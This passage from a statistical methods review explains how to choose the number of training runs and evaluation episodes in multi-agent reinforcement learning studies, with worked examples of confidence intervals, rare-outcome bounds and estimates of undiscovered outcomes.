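In *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, Huang (2026) calculated how much this matters. The paper is about leaderboards of AI agents, but its test case applies directly to training runs. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of producing a population that keeps left and a 20% chance of producing one that keeps right, and two populations are compatible if they keep to the same side. The true compatibility rate is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

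The standard error of the measured rate is 7.7 percentage points, but it would be 1.7 points if the 780 pairings were independent. A 95% interval that treats them as independent contains the true rate only 31% of the time. With 160 runs and 12,720 pairings, that share falls to 16%, because the calculated interval shrinks faster than the real error.

For large $n$, the variance of the average over all pairings is approximately

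$$\frac{4\zeta}{n},$$

where $\zeta$ is the variance, across populations, of each one's average compatibility with the rest. In the example, a left-keeping population is compatible with 80% of others and a right-keeping one with 20%, so $\zeta$ = 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.0576. The number of pairings does not appear in the formula.

Playing all 780 pairings is still worthwhile. They carry about as much information as 37 independent pairings, whereas splitting the 40 populations into separate pairs would give only 20 pairings. The confidence interval has to treat the run as the unit. One way is to draw whole runs at random with replacement, recalculate the rate from the pairings among them, and repeat this many times. Another is to leave out one run at a time, with all its pairings, and measure how much the rate changes. In Huang's test case, the second method gave intervals that contained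 the true rate 93% to 94% of the time.

Studies that train in one go and then compare many combinations can use the same approach. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often a statistical procedure gives the wrong answer on pairs of trajectories. Because the same trajectory appears in several pairs, the paper calculates one error rate per seed and bases its conclusions on those 100 rates.

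None of this applies if the question is only about these 40 populations. Their compatibility rate is then a fixed number, and the only uncertainty comes from measuring each pairing with a limited number of episodes.

### Claims about trained agents and claims about algorithms

*TANDEM*, the October 2026 study that trained each method once per task, shows how to make a careful claim about particular trained agents. It compares its new method with six others on nine cooperative tasks. Every method trains with random seed 42 and then plays one episode in each of 100 unseen worlds. All methods play in the same worlds, so the test compares them world by world, which removes the differences in difficulty. When simulated robots had to find hidden targets, the new method's average return was 3.70, and the best rival, a standard algorithm called MAPPO, got 2.63, a statistically significant difference.

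That result supports the claim that the winning team would also beat the other team in new worlds of the same kind. It doesn't show that the new method would win again if training were repeated with seed 43. All the methods share seed 42, but their networks have different shapes, so the same stream of random numbers produces different initial weights. The seed could therefore still favour one method, although the main text argues that sharing it rules this out. The supplementary material correctly treats the comparisons as conditional on that seed.

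In the study's ablations on a larger version of the target task, three variants with part of the method removed or disabled scored significantly higher than the full method, with returns of 7.71, 8.78 and 9.10 against 6.91. Those parts may be harmful on that task, or seed 42 may have suited the variants better. Running a thousand more evaluation episodes would not show which explanation is right, but a few more training runs of each variant and the full method might.

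The nine tasks do provide some evidence about the algorithms, because each needed its own training run. The new method scored higher than MAPPO on eight of them. If the two methods were equally likely to score higher on each task, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. But the tasks come from only three domains, so they are not nine unrelated tests.

### What the seed should change

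The outcome frequency depends on the distribution of starting points, so researchers have to decide what to redraw with each new seed. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that when sellers learn prices by Q-learning, their initial tables of estimated values can alone determine the outcome. In their model, sellers experiment until a deadline and afterwards always charge the price with the highest estimated value. If every initial entry is drawn at random from the same range, the tables may by chance rank a particular high price first in every situation, and by a wide margin. If the sellers then learn little before the deadline, their experiments cannot overturn that ranking, and they charge the high price from the deadline on.

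The proof's lower limit on the probability is extremely low. It is below 0.4% with two sellers and two possible prices, and below $10^{-500}$ with 15 prices. Chica and colleagues call the limit crude, since it counts only the cases where every entry in the initial tables has a suitable value. The proof shows that the initial tables can be enough to produce collusion, but not how often they do. It also has a strict condition on learning, which is that the learning rates over the whole experimentation period must add up to less than 1/4.

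Fixing the initial tables would not remove the randomness. Chica and colleagues also proved that sellers who start with all values at zero can get stuck at the high price, for example if they all pick it in every period of experimentation and never find out that undercutting is profitable. By the same argument, they can get stuck at the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices they happen to try. Starting from zero and starting from random tables are therefore both legitimate, but they lead to estimates of different outcome frequencies.

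A small coding decision can have the same effect. The two gradient learners in the Stag Hunt reach stag only if their initial probabilities of hunting it add up to more than 1.5. With independent starting probabilities, that happens in 12.5% of runs. If the program gives both learners the same seed, so that they start with the same probability, they reach stag whenever that probability is above 3/4, which is 25% of runs.

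A sensible rule is to redraw, with each new seed, everything that would vary across the new runs the conclusion is about. For neural networks, that normally means the initial weights, the sampling of actions, the order in which the algorithm uses stored experience and the chance events in the environment. The game, the algorithm's settings, the training length and the labelling rule stay fixed because they define the frequency being estimated.

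Shared code can accidentally keep a source of variation fixed across training runs. In *TANDEM*, the training worlds depend only on the episode number, so a second random seed would change the initial weights and the sampled actions, but the agents would still train on the same 12,000 or so worlds in the same order. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it also makes any estimate of how often an outcome occurs conditional on that one sequence of worlds. A study should either state this condition or vary the sequence between runs.

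To find out which source of randomness decides the outcome, researchers can cross the sources, for example by combining each of 20 initial tables with each of 20 exploration sequences. The resulting 400 runs are not 400 independent observations, because each table and each sequence appears in 20 of them. If the 20 runs that share a table all end the same way, and this holds for almost every table, then the table decides the outcome.

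### Keeping tuning seeds apart

Before the main experiment, researchers usually try several settings, such as learning rates, and keep the best. They can't also use the seeds from this tuning to report the result. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned single agents automatically and then tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. In one task, scored by cost, the best settings found by one tuning tool averaged 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on the new seeds. Tuning on five seeds at once did not help that tool, which averaged 79 on the tuning seeds and 465 on the new ones. A simple random search with three tuning seeds did much better, averaging 88 on the tuning seeds and 99 on the new ones.

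Choosing a setting by its results and then reporting those same runs can easily inflate outcome frequencies. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings with five seeds each, and every setting has a 50% chance of leading to cooperation in each run. There is a 98% chance that at least one setting produces cooperation in four or five of its runs, and a 47% chance that at least one produces it in all five. Reporting those runs would give a frequency of 80% or 100% instead of 50%. New runs of the chosen setting would give an unbiased estimate.

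The same goes for runs that suggested the hypothesis. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a single-agent study, chose learning rates on three seeds and excluded those seeds from every evaluation. But its first experiment, with 30 seeds, included the three from the pilot that had prompted it. Rerunning those three reproduced the pilot's weights exactly, so only the other 27 were new evidence. The gap was so large and consistent that this did not affect the conclusion.

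### How many episodes per run

A single trained agent's score can vary a lot from episode to episode. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and ran every trained agent for 100 episodes. In Q\*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm each had two separate clusters of scores, and their mean of about 2,425 was among their least frequent scores. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the scores of different agents were combined.

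If half of all episodes are cooperative, every population may cooperate half the time, or half of the populations may always cooperate and the rest never. A histogram of all the episodes together looks the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers need several episodes from each run and have to keep the runs separate. Clary and colleagues warn that with only a few games per agent, seeds can look different even when all the variation comes from the games.

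Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the *between-run variance*, which measures real differences among trained populations, and $\sigma_w^2$ the *within-run variance*, which measures differences among episodes of the same population. The average of $m$ episodes from one run has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$. Averaging over $n$ independent runs divides this by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

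More episodes shrink only the second term. The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, when both standard deviations are 0.3.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Episodes in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.134 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.042 |

With five runs, playing a hundred times as many episodes barely changes the standard error. Fifty runs of 10 episodes each give an estimate three times as precise as five runs of 1,000 each, with a tenth as many episodes in total. Treating the 5,000 episodes from the five runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.006, which is too small by a factor of 22.

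Medical statisticians face the same problem in trials that assign whole schools or hospitals to a treatment and measure many people in each. They measure the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. Copas and Hooper (2021) explain in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* that dividing the number of measurements by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of measurements per cluster, gives the effective sample size. Here $\rho$ is 0.5, so the 5,000 episodes from five runs are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and the 500 episodes from 50 runs are equivalent to about 91. Many clusters are necessary when $\rho$ is close to 1, and their size hardly matters, but a few large clusters are as good as many small ones when $\rho$ is close to 0.

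Of course, 50 runs also need ten times as much training as five. Suppose a run costs $c_r$, an episode costs $c_e$ and the budget is $B$. The budget then pays for $n = B/(c_r + m c_e)$ runs. Putting this into the variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_r\sigma_b^2 + c_e\sigma_w^2 + m\,c_e\sigma_b^2 + \frac{c_r\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

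$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_e}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

If a step takes the same compute in training and evaluation, a run of 2 million steps takes as much compute as 20,000 evaluation episodes of 100 steps. With equal variances, the best number of episodes per run is then $\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or about 141. The next table shows how much is lost by choosing a different number and adjusting the number of runs to keep total compute the same.

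| Episodes per run | Extra variance compared with the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 32 | 2% |
| 141 | 0% |
| 320 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 48% |

Any number of episodes between about 30 and 1,000 is nearly as good as the optimum, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough, and the benchmark default of 320 final episodes is reasonable. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* finds a similarly flat optimum in medicine. In its example, a subject costs 60 and each measurement 10, and the formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject. The study would cost 8,400 with four measurements per subject and 8,640 with three, but 12,180 with one.

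The optimal number of episodes per run falls when populations differ a lot from each other. If some cooperate and others fight, the between-run variance may be nine times the within-run variance, which lowers the optimum from 141 to 47. If a trained population does the same thing in every episode, one episode per run is enough. If every seed leads to the same outcome, the between-run variance is zero and the whole budget should go into episodes of a single run. Researchers can rarely assume this, although Leonte and colleagues proved it for an idealized kind of learning with enough exploration.

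A pilot with several runs and several episodes per run is enough to estimate both variances. The within-run variance is the average of the variances calculated for each run. The variance of the run averages includes both the between-run variance and $\sigma_w^2/m$, so subtracting $\sigma_w^2/m$ gives the between-run variance. If three episodes per run give run averages with a variance of 0.12, and the within-run variance is 0.09, the between-run variance is 0.12 − 0.09/3 = 0.09.

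Variance estimates from one algorithm may not apply to another. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), a study of single agents, divided the variance in its scores among tasks, settings, seeds and episodes, and found that the shares differed between methods and between types of task. It also notes that a method that always fails has almost no variance between seeds. A pilot in which no population learns anything will therefore greatly underestimate the between-run variance.

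### An experiment that measured both

Reveron-Fonseca estimated these variances for a task in which a single agent searches a small grid for a red ball and sees only the squares in front of it. Two kinds of network, one with memory and one without, trained on the same 30 seeds. Each of the 60 trained agents played each of 64 test maps four times, with different random numbers for its choice of actions each time.

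For seed $s$, map $k$ and replay $r$, the variance model is

$$y_{skr} = \mu + a_s + b_k + c_{sk} + e_{skr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_s$ is how much better or worse that seed's agent is than average, and $b_k$ is how easy the map is for everyone. The term $c_{sk}$ covers maps that suit one seed's agent better than another's, and $e_{skr}$ is the luck of a single replay. With $n$ seeds, $K$ maps and $R$ replays, the variance of the mean is

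$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nK} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nKR} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the term with the same letter, so $\sigma_b^2$ now refers to maps.

The last term doesn't contain $n$. It cancels when we compare two methods on the same maps and draw conclusions only about those maps, but it stays if the conclusions are about new maps. For the agents without memory, the 64 maps alone contributed an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way, which more seeds could not reduce.

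On the 64 test maps, the agents with memory found the ball in 84% of episodes and those without in 59%. Replay luck accounted for 25% of the variation between seeds in this gap, so most of it reflected real differences between seeds. But replay luck accounted for 76% of the variation in a common summary of the learning curve, a yes/no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task. An agent passed if it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 validation maps at two consecutive checkpoints. When the same saved agents played again, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 seeds with memory.

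The table shows how many seeds a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the two networks, if both train on the same seeds.

| True gap | Final success, one evaluation | Final success, three evaluations | "Acquired" verdict, one evaluation | "Acquired" verdict, three evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 3 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 points | 11 | 9 | 93 | 46 |
| 5 points | 43 | 36 | 369 | 183 |

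For final success, about ten seeds are enough to detect a 10-point gap, and repeating the evaluations barely reduces that number. The verdict requires about a hundred seeds, or half that with three evaluations per seed. If the estimated variances are right, it would require about 22 seeds even with unlimited evaluations. That figure is rough, because the estimate of real variation in the verdict is very uncertain and could be zero.

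The yes/no verdict is so noisy because many agents were close to the pass mark, where a small change in measured success rate can reverse it. Training lasted 200,000 steps, and the median agent that passed did so at 170,000, when success rates had only recently reached 75%. With 32 maps, replay luck alone moves a success rate by around 5 points in either direction, so an agent whose true rate is 76% can easily fail, and one at 74% can pass.

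The comparison is somewhat unfair to the verdict, though, because a 10-point gap in the share of seeds that pass is not equivalent to a 10-point gap in success. In the experiment, 26 of the 30 agents with memory passed and none of those without did, so a 25-point gap in success became an 87-point gap in verdicts, which would have been detectable with a handful of seeds. The verdict is a poor tool when two conditions are close or when the exact frequency matters, which is the usual situation in a study of outcomes.

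### When extra episodes help

Outcome labels are also yes/no verdicts, so they have the same weakness, but only for populations near the threshold. Suppose a population counts as cooperative if it cooperates in more than half of its episodes. The table shows the chance of mislabeling it, assuming the episodes are independent.

| True share of cooperative episodes | 11 episodes | 101 episodes | 1,001 episodes |
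|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.03% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 70% | 8% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 55% | 37% | 16% | 0.07% |

If all populations cooperate either 90% or 10% of the time, eleven episodes are enough to label each one, and the remaining effort should go into new runs. If many cooperate close to 50% of the time, eleven episodes would mislabel a large share of them, and new runs would only add more unreliable labels.

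Researchers often don't need to evaluate every population for the same number of episodes. They could play 11 episodes with each population and continue to 1,001 only if between 3 and 8 of the 11 were cooperative. About 92% of populations with a true rate of 55% would get the longer evaluation, compared with 9% of those with a true rate of 90%. Researchers have to fix the rule in advance and apply it equally on both sides of the threshold. If they rechecked only the populations that looked uncooperative, they would correct cooperative populations misclassified as uncooperative but not the reverse, which would raise the measured cooperation frequency.

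## How many runs it takes to estimate outcome frequencies

Once every run has a label, estimating an outcome frequency is like estimating the bias of a coin. Suppose each new run has probability $p$ of ending in cooperation. Among $n$ independent runs under the same conditions, the number $X$ that cooperate then follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The observed share $\hat p = X/n$ equals $p$ on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This formula doesn't include the number of agents, the size of their networks or the length of training, so a population of a hundred large networks needs no more runs than a pair of small Q-tables with the same outcome frequency. The formula assumes that the labels are correct, and extra runs can't correct the errors from a bad labelling rule.

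### Intervals for one frequency

The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The usual 95% interval is based on two approximations: the binomial distribution is close to a bell curve, and the observed share $\hat p$ can replace the unknown true frequency in the standard error. Both fail when the true frequency is near 0 or 1. If none of 30 runs ends in conflict, $\hat p$ is 0 and the interval has zero width, as if the runs had proved that conflict is impossible. When the true conflict frequency is 5%, this happens in 21% of 30-run studies. The interval contains the true frequency in only 78% of all such studies, instead of 95%.

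The Wilson interval removes the second approximation. It contains every value of $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

so the standard error comes from the candidate value $p$ and not from the observed share. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

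The Clopper–Pearson interval also avoids the bell curve, using binomial probabilities directly. If $k$ runs reach the outcome, the upper limit is the frequency at which $k$ or fewer runs would reach it only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the frequency at which $k$ or more would reach it only 2.5% of the time.

In the example with 30 runs and a true frequency of 5%, the Wilson interval contains the true value in 94% of studies and the Clopper–Pearson interval in 98%. The next table compares all three intervals when a fifth of the runs reach an outcome.

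| Runs | Runs with the outcome | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 10 | 2 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 3% to 56% |
| 30 | 6 | 6% to 34% | 10% to 37% | 8% to 39% |
| 100 | 20 | 12% to 28% | 13% to 29% | 13% to 29% |
| 385 | 77 | 16% to 24% | 16% to 24% | 16% to 24% |

With 100 runs, the choice of interval hardly matters for an outcome this common, but it still matters for rare ones. With one conflict in 100 runs, the usual interval goes from −1% to 3%, while the other two both have an upper limit of 5.4%.

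The Wilson interval is a sensible default, but when the outcome is very rare it can contain the true frequency much less than 95% of the time. With ten runs and a true frequency of 1.7%, it does so only 84% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, but it always has at least a 95% chance of containing the true frequency. It is the safer choice when a conclusion depends on one of the interval's limits, such as a claim that conflict happens in fewer than 5% of runs.

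For planning, the least favourable frequency is one half, where the standard error is largest. A margin of $d$ either way then requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{d^2},$$

which is 97 runs for 10 percentage points and 385 for 5. Opinion surveys use the same calculation. *Should Medical Assistance in Dying Be Extended to Incompetent Patients With Dementia?*, a survey protocol from Quebec, asks for 385 respondents per group. Ten runs give a margin of 31 points and 30 runs give 18. Halving the margin always takes four times as many runs.

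A fixed margin in percentage points is not much use for rare outcomes, since "2%, give or take 5 points" could mean almost never or one run in 15. Allen-Moran, Satterthwaite and Mohr (2013), in *Sample Size Recommendations for Estimating Stock Composition Using Genetic Stock Identification (GSI)*, faced this problem when planning how many salmon to sample from a mixture of stocks. One of their targets limits the standard error to a fraction $c$ of the frequency itself, which requires

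$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,c^2}.$$

With $c$ at 20%, estimating an outcome's frequency takes 75 runs if the outcome occurs in 25% of runs, about 800 if it occurs in 3%, and about 2,500 if it occurs in 1%.

### Outcomes that never appeared

The chance that $n$ runs all miss an outcome is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit on the frequency of an outcome that did not appear:

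$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of five runs ends in conflict, the true frequency of conflict could still be as high as 45%, using a one-sided 95% upper limit. With no conflict in 10 runs, the limit is 26%. It falls to 9.5% for 30 runs and 3% for 100. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 10 runs without conflict extends to 31%, because it allows only a 2.5% error on that side, so a paper should state which kind it uses.

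The same formula can be turned around to plan a search. To have probability $Q$ of seeing an outcome at least once, a study needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1-Q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

runs. For a 95% chance, that is 29 runs if the frequency is 10%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. Allen-Moran and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, a 99.9% chance of catching any stock that makes up at least 1% of the fish, which takes a sample of 688. Someone who wouldn't trust a single odd run could ask for two sightings instead of one. At a frequency of 10%, that raises the requirement from 29 runs to 46.

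Huang, Morvan and colleagues (2019), in *SPSC*, measured how often a set of 50 runs misses a possible outcome. They simulated predators and prey 30,000 times. Both species died out in 0.65% of runs, only the predators died out in 1.26%, and both survived in 98.1%. They then made 1,000 separate sets of 50 runs. Only 24% of the sets included a run where both species died out, 46% included one where only the predators did, and 10% included all three outcomes. A set would need about 460 runs to have a 95% chance of including the rarest outcome.

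Their own method finds rare endings more often. It pauses 50 simulations at regular intervals, groups them by similarity, keeps one representative of each group and clones the representatives to get back to 50. It found one rare ending in 33% of sets and the other in 62%. Researchers could try a similar method with saved checkpoints of partly trained populations. But clones share a history, so they are not independent runs, and the binomial intervals don't apply to them.

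### Several outcome classes at once

Most studies report more than one frequency, for example for cooperation, defection and runs that did not settle. If each gets its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true frequency is greater than 5%. Thompson (1987) gave a method for finding the smallest sample in which all the estimated shares are within their chosen distances of the true shares at the same time, with at least a chosen probability (Lukaszewicz 2018, *Sample Size Estimation in the Multinomial Model*).

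In the bell-curve approximation, the chance that the estimate for class $k$ is off by more than $d$ is

$$2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt n}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The chance that at least one class is off by that much is no greater than the sum of these terms. The required $n$ is the smallest that keeps the sum at or below 5% for every possible set of frequencies.

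At 95% confidence, the worst case is three classes with a frequency of one third each. Every class can then be off 1.67% of the time, which corresponds to 2.394 standard errors, so

$$n = \frac{2.394^2 \times \frac13 \times \frac23}{d^2}.$$

This gives 128 runs for a margin of 10 percentage points and 510 for 5. More classes do not increase these numbers. The frequencies must add up to 100%, so with more classes, most are smaller, and estimates for small classes have smaller errors in percentage points. With two classes, 97 and 385 runs are enough, because an error in one frequency always comes with an equal error in the other. At 99% confidence, the requirement for a margin of 5 points rises from 510 to 788 runs. *The Contribution of Walking to School in Students' Physical Activity* took this figure from Thompson's table to plan a survey.

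A researcher who has a rough idea of the frequencies often needs fewer runs. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* gives a formula that uses the largest value of $p_k(1-p_k)$ among the expected frequencies instead of the largest possible value. If the three expected frequencies are 80%, 15% and 5%, the formula gives 367 runs for a margin of 5 percentage points. The 5% outcome would still be poorly measured, because the margin is as large as the frequency itself.

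### How much is still undiscovered

The 3% limit after 100 runs applies to a single outcome that the researcher named in advance, not to the combined frequency of all the outcomes that have not appeared. Suppose agents invent their own signals and could arrive at any of 1,000 languages, each with a frequency of 0.1%. A hundred runs would produce about 95 different languages, and the next run would have a 90% chance of producing a new one.

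The Good–Turing estimate measures this combined frequency from the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once. If $f_1$ is that number, the estimate is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why it works, consider outcome $k$ with frequency $p_k$. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n$ runs is $n p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all outcomes and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1},$$

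and the right-hand side is exactly the average unseen share after $n-1$ runs. In the example with 1,000 languages, about 91 of the 95 would have appeared only once, for an estimate of 91%. The estimate needs no assumption about the number of outcomes or their frequencies. But when only a few outcomes exist, $f_1$ is usually 0, 1 or 2, and one run more or less can change the estimate completely.

In their 1985 report *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, Boender and Rinnooy Kan derived an alternative for a problem with the same structure. To find the lowest point of a complicated function, a computer starts from many random points and moves downhill from each until it reaches a local minimum. The chance of reaching a given minimum is the relative size of its basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, and nobody knows in advance how many minima there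 are. The result holds for any fixed distribution of starting points, not just a uniform one.

Their method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, a statement of what was plausible beforehand. In their prior, every number of outcomes is equally likely, and for a given number, so is every way of dividing the probability among them. After $n$ runs with $w$ distinct outcomes, the expected share of outcomes not yet seen is

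$$E[U] = \frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad n > w+2.$$

How often each outcome appeared makes no difference. The table compares this average with the 95% limit for a single outcome named in advance.

| Runs | 95% limit for one named outcome | Expected unseen share, 2 outcomes seen | Expected unseen share, 4 outcomes seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 30% | not defined |
| 10 | 26% | 6.7% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
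| 100 | 3.0% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 385 | 0.8% | 0.004% | 0.01% |

The limit is the largest frequency that would still leave a 5% chance of missing the outcome, whereas the expected share is an average over every possibility under the prior. That average includes the possibility that no outcome is missing, which has a probability of 94% after 100 runs with two outcomes. The prior also gives little weight to very lopsided splits. For example, if there are two outcomes, it gives only a 2% chance that the second has a frequency below 2%.

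That assumption can be badly wrong for trained populations, where one outcome often dominates. In the predator–prey example, 38% of all sets of 50 runs would show only survival. For those sets, Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula would put the unseen share at 0.08% and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, but the true share is 1.9%. If a researcher had named "some species dies out" as an outcome in advance, the 95% upper limit on its share would be 5.8%, which is above the true value. The limit is therefore the number to report for a rare but harmful outcome.

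The Bayesian result is more useful for deciding whether to continue searching. Boender and Rinnooy Kan estimate the total number of outcomes as

$$\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2}$$

and suggest, as a simple rule, stopping when this rounds to the number already seen. That takes 17 runs if two outcomes have appeared, 30 if three have, and 233 if ten have. It is a lenient rule. After 30 runs with three outcomes, their model still gives a 34% chance that at least one more exists.

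Another of their rules measures the value of finding a new outcome in runs. The search continues as long as the expected unseen share is greater than one divided by that value. If a new outcome is worth 1,000 runs and three outcomes have appeared so far, the search stops at 111 runs. They tried their rules on standard test functions with between 2 and 10 known minima. For the function with ten minima, only the strictest of four rules continued for long enough, and it continued for about twice as long as necessary.

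None of these methods can detect an outcome that the labelling rule has no class for. If the rule labels every run as either cooperation or defection, a third kind of behaviour will be counted as one of the two, however many runs there are. Researchers should therefore look through the runs that fit their class poorly before estimating what is missing. Splitting classes too finely causes the opposite error, because counting nine equivalent conventions separately raises both $w$ and $f_1$.

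### The same quantity in physics

Physicists use a closely related measure called basin stability. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, define it through the volume of a state's basin of attraction. In practice, they choose a region of starting points, run simulations from $T$ random points in it and count the $M$ runs that reach the state. The estimate $M/T$ has a binomial standard error, which is below 2.3 percentage points with 500 runs.

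Banerjee (2023) points out that this error depends only on the number of starts, not the number of dimensions. Menck and colleagues used this to study networks of 100 oscillators with three variables each. They could easily count how many random starts ended up in a basin without having to map it in 300 dimensions, which would be infeasible.

In the Stag Hunt, an outcome could stay stable while its basin shrank. Menck and colleagues use a simple model of the Amazon to show that even the speed of recovery from small disturbances can stay the same. Forest cover $C$ grows at rate $r$ and dies at rate $x$, but only grows if it is above a threshold $C_{\text{crit}}$:

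$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \begin{cases} r(1-C)C - xC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}},\\ -xC & \text{if } C < C_{\text{crit}}.\end{cases}$$

The model has a stable forest state at $1 - x/r$ and a stable savanna state at 0. Starting points above the threshold $C_{\text{crit}}$ lead to forest, so if starting points are uniform between 0 and 1, the forest's basin stability is $1 - C_{\text{crit}}$. If a drier climate raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 while the forest state stays at 0.6, the forest's basin stability falls from 80% to 50%, but the forest recovers from small disturbances as fast as before. Similarly, testing whether a trained population returns to its state after a small disturbance would not show how often training leads to that state.

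Basin stability equals the outcome frequency if the starting point alone determines the outcome and the random starts follow the same distribution as in training. In most multi-agent learning, however, one starting point can lead to several outcomes. Both measures also depend on how the starting points are chosen. Menck and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different starting region and found the same overall pattern. Researchers can do a similar check by changing how they initialize the agents.

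### Rules from agent-based modelling

Agent-based modellers, who simulate many individuals that follow programmed rules, have their own conventions for the number of runs. In *Agent-Based Modelling*, Shoukat and Moghadas (2020) describe a common objection to the field, that one random run can't support a reliable conclusion. A partial answer is that a single run proves the rules can produce the result, though it doesn't show how often they do.

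*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) cites recent reviews which found that nearly all studies whose agents are language models report only one run. Tomašević and colleagues simulated an online forum 30 times, but even 30 runs have a 5% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 9.5% of the time.

One textbook rule begins with a pilot of 150 runs. It then chooses $n$ so that the 95% margin for the mean of some measurement is 5% of that mean:

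$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{0.05\, \bar x}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation in the pilot. Huang and colleagues applied this to the number of predators and got 3,600 runs. That is a lot, but it only makes the *average number of predators* precise. With 3,600 runs, the 95% margin for the 0.65% frequency of total extinction is about 0.26 points, or 40% of its value. Reducing that to 5% of its value would take around 235,000 runs.

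*Consistency analysis* is a more elaborate method. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, explain it in these steps:

1. Make 20 separate sets of runs at each of several sizes, such as 1, 5, 50, 100 and 300 runs per set. This takes 9,120 runs in total.
2. At each size, compare the first set with the other 19. The measure is the probability that a random run from one set scores higher than a random run from the other, with ties counting as half:

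$$A = \Pr(X_B > X_C) + \tfrac12 \Pr(X_B = X_C).$$

3. Two identical sets give 0.5. If $A$ is below 0.5, replace it by $1 - A$, so that only the size of the difference counts.
4. Choose the smallest size at which all 19 values are at most 0.56.

Their worked example is a model of cancer cells exposed to a drug, which measures the share of damaged cells and the total number of cells. The largest values of $A$ for these measurements were 0.61 and 0.59 with 50 runs per set, and 0.55 and 0.56 with 100, so they chose 100 runs.

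This result shows that in their model, one set of 100 runs had nearly the same distribution of scores as each of 19 others. It doesn't show that 100 runs are enough for an outcome frequency. For a yes/no outcome with observed shares $\hat p_B$ and $\hat p_C$, the measure simplifies to

$$A = \frac12 + \frac{\hat p_B - \hat p_C}{2}.$$

A value of 0.56 therefore allows a gap of 12 percentage points, so one set could have 50% cooperation and another 62%. The cut-off comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention for a "small" difference between two bell curves. Hamis and colleagues advise modellers to choose their own.

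The recommended number also depends partly on chance. If an outcome's true frequency is 50%, sets of 100 runs would pass the test a little under half the time, so two researchers with the same model could easily get different answers. Rare outcomes cause a worse problem. If an outcome's true frequency is 1%, there is an 82% chance that it appears in none of the 20 single-run sets. All the sets then agree, so the recommended number is one.

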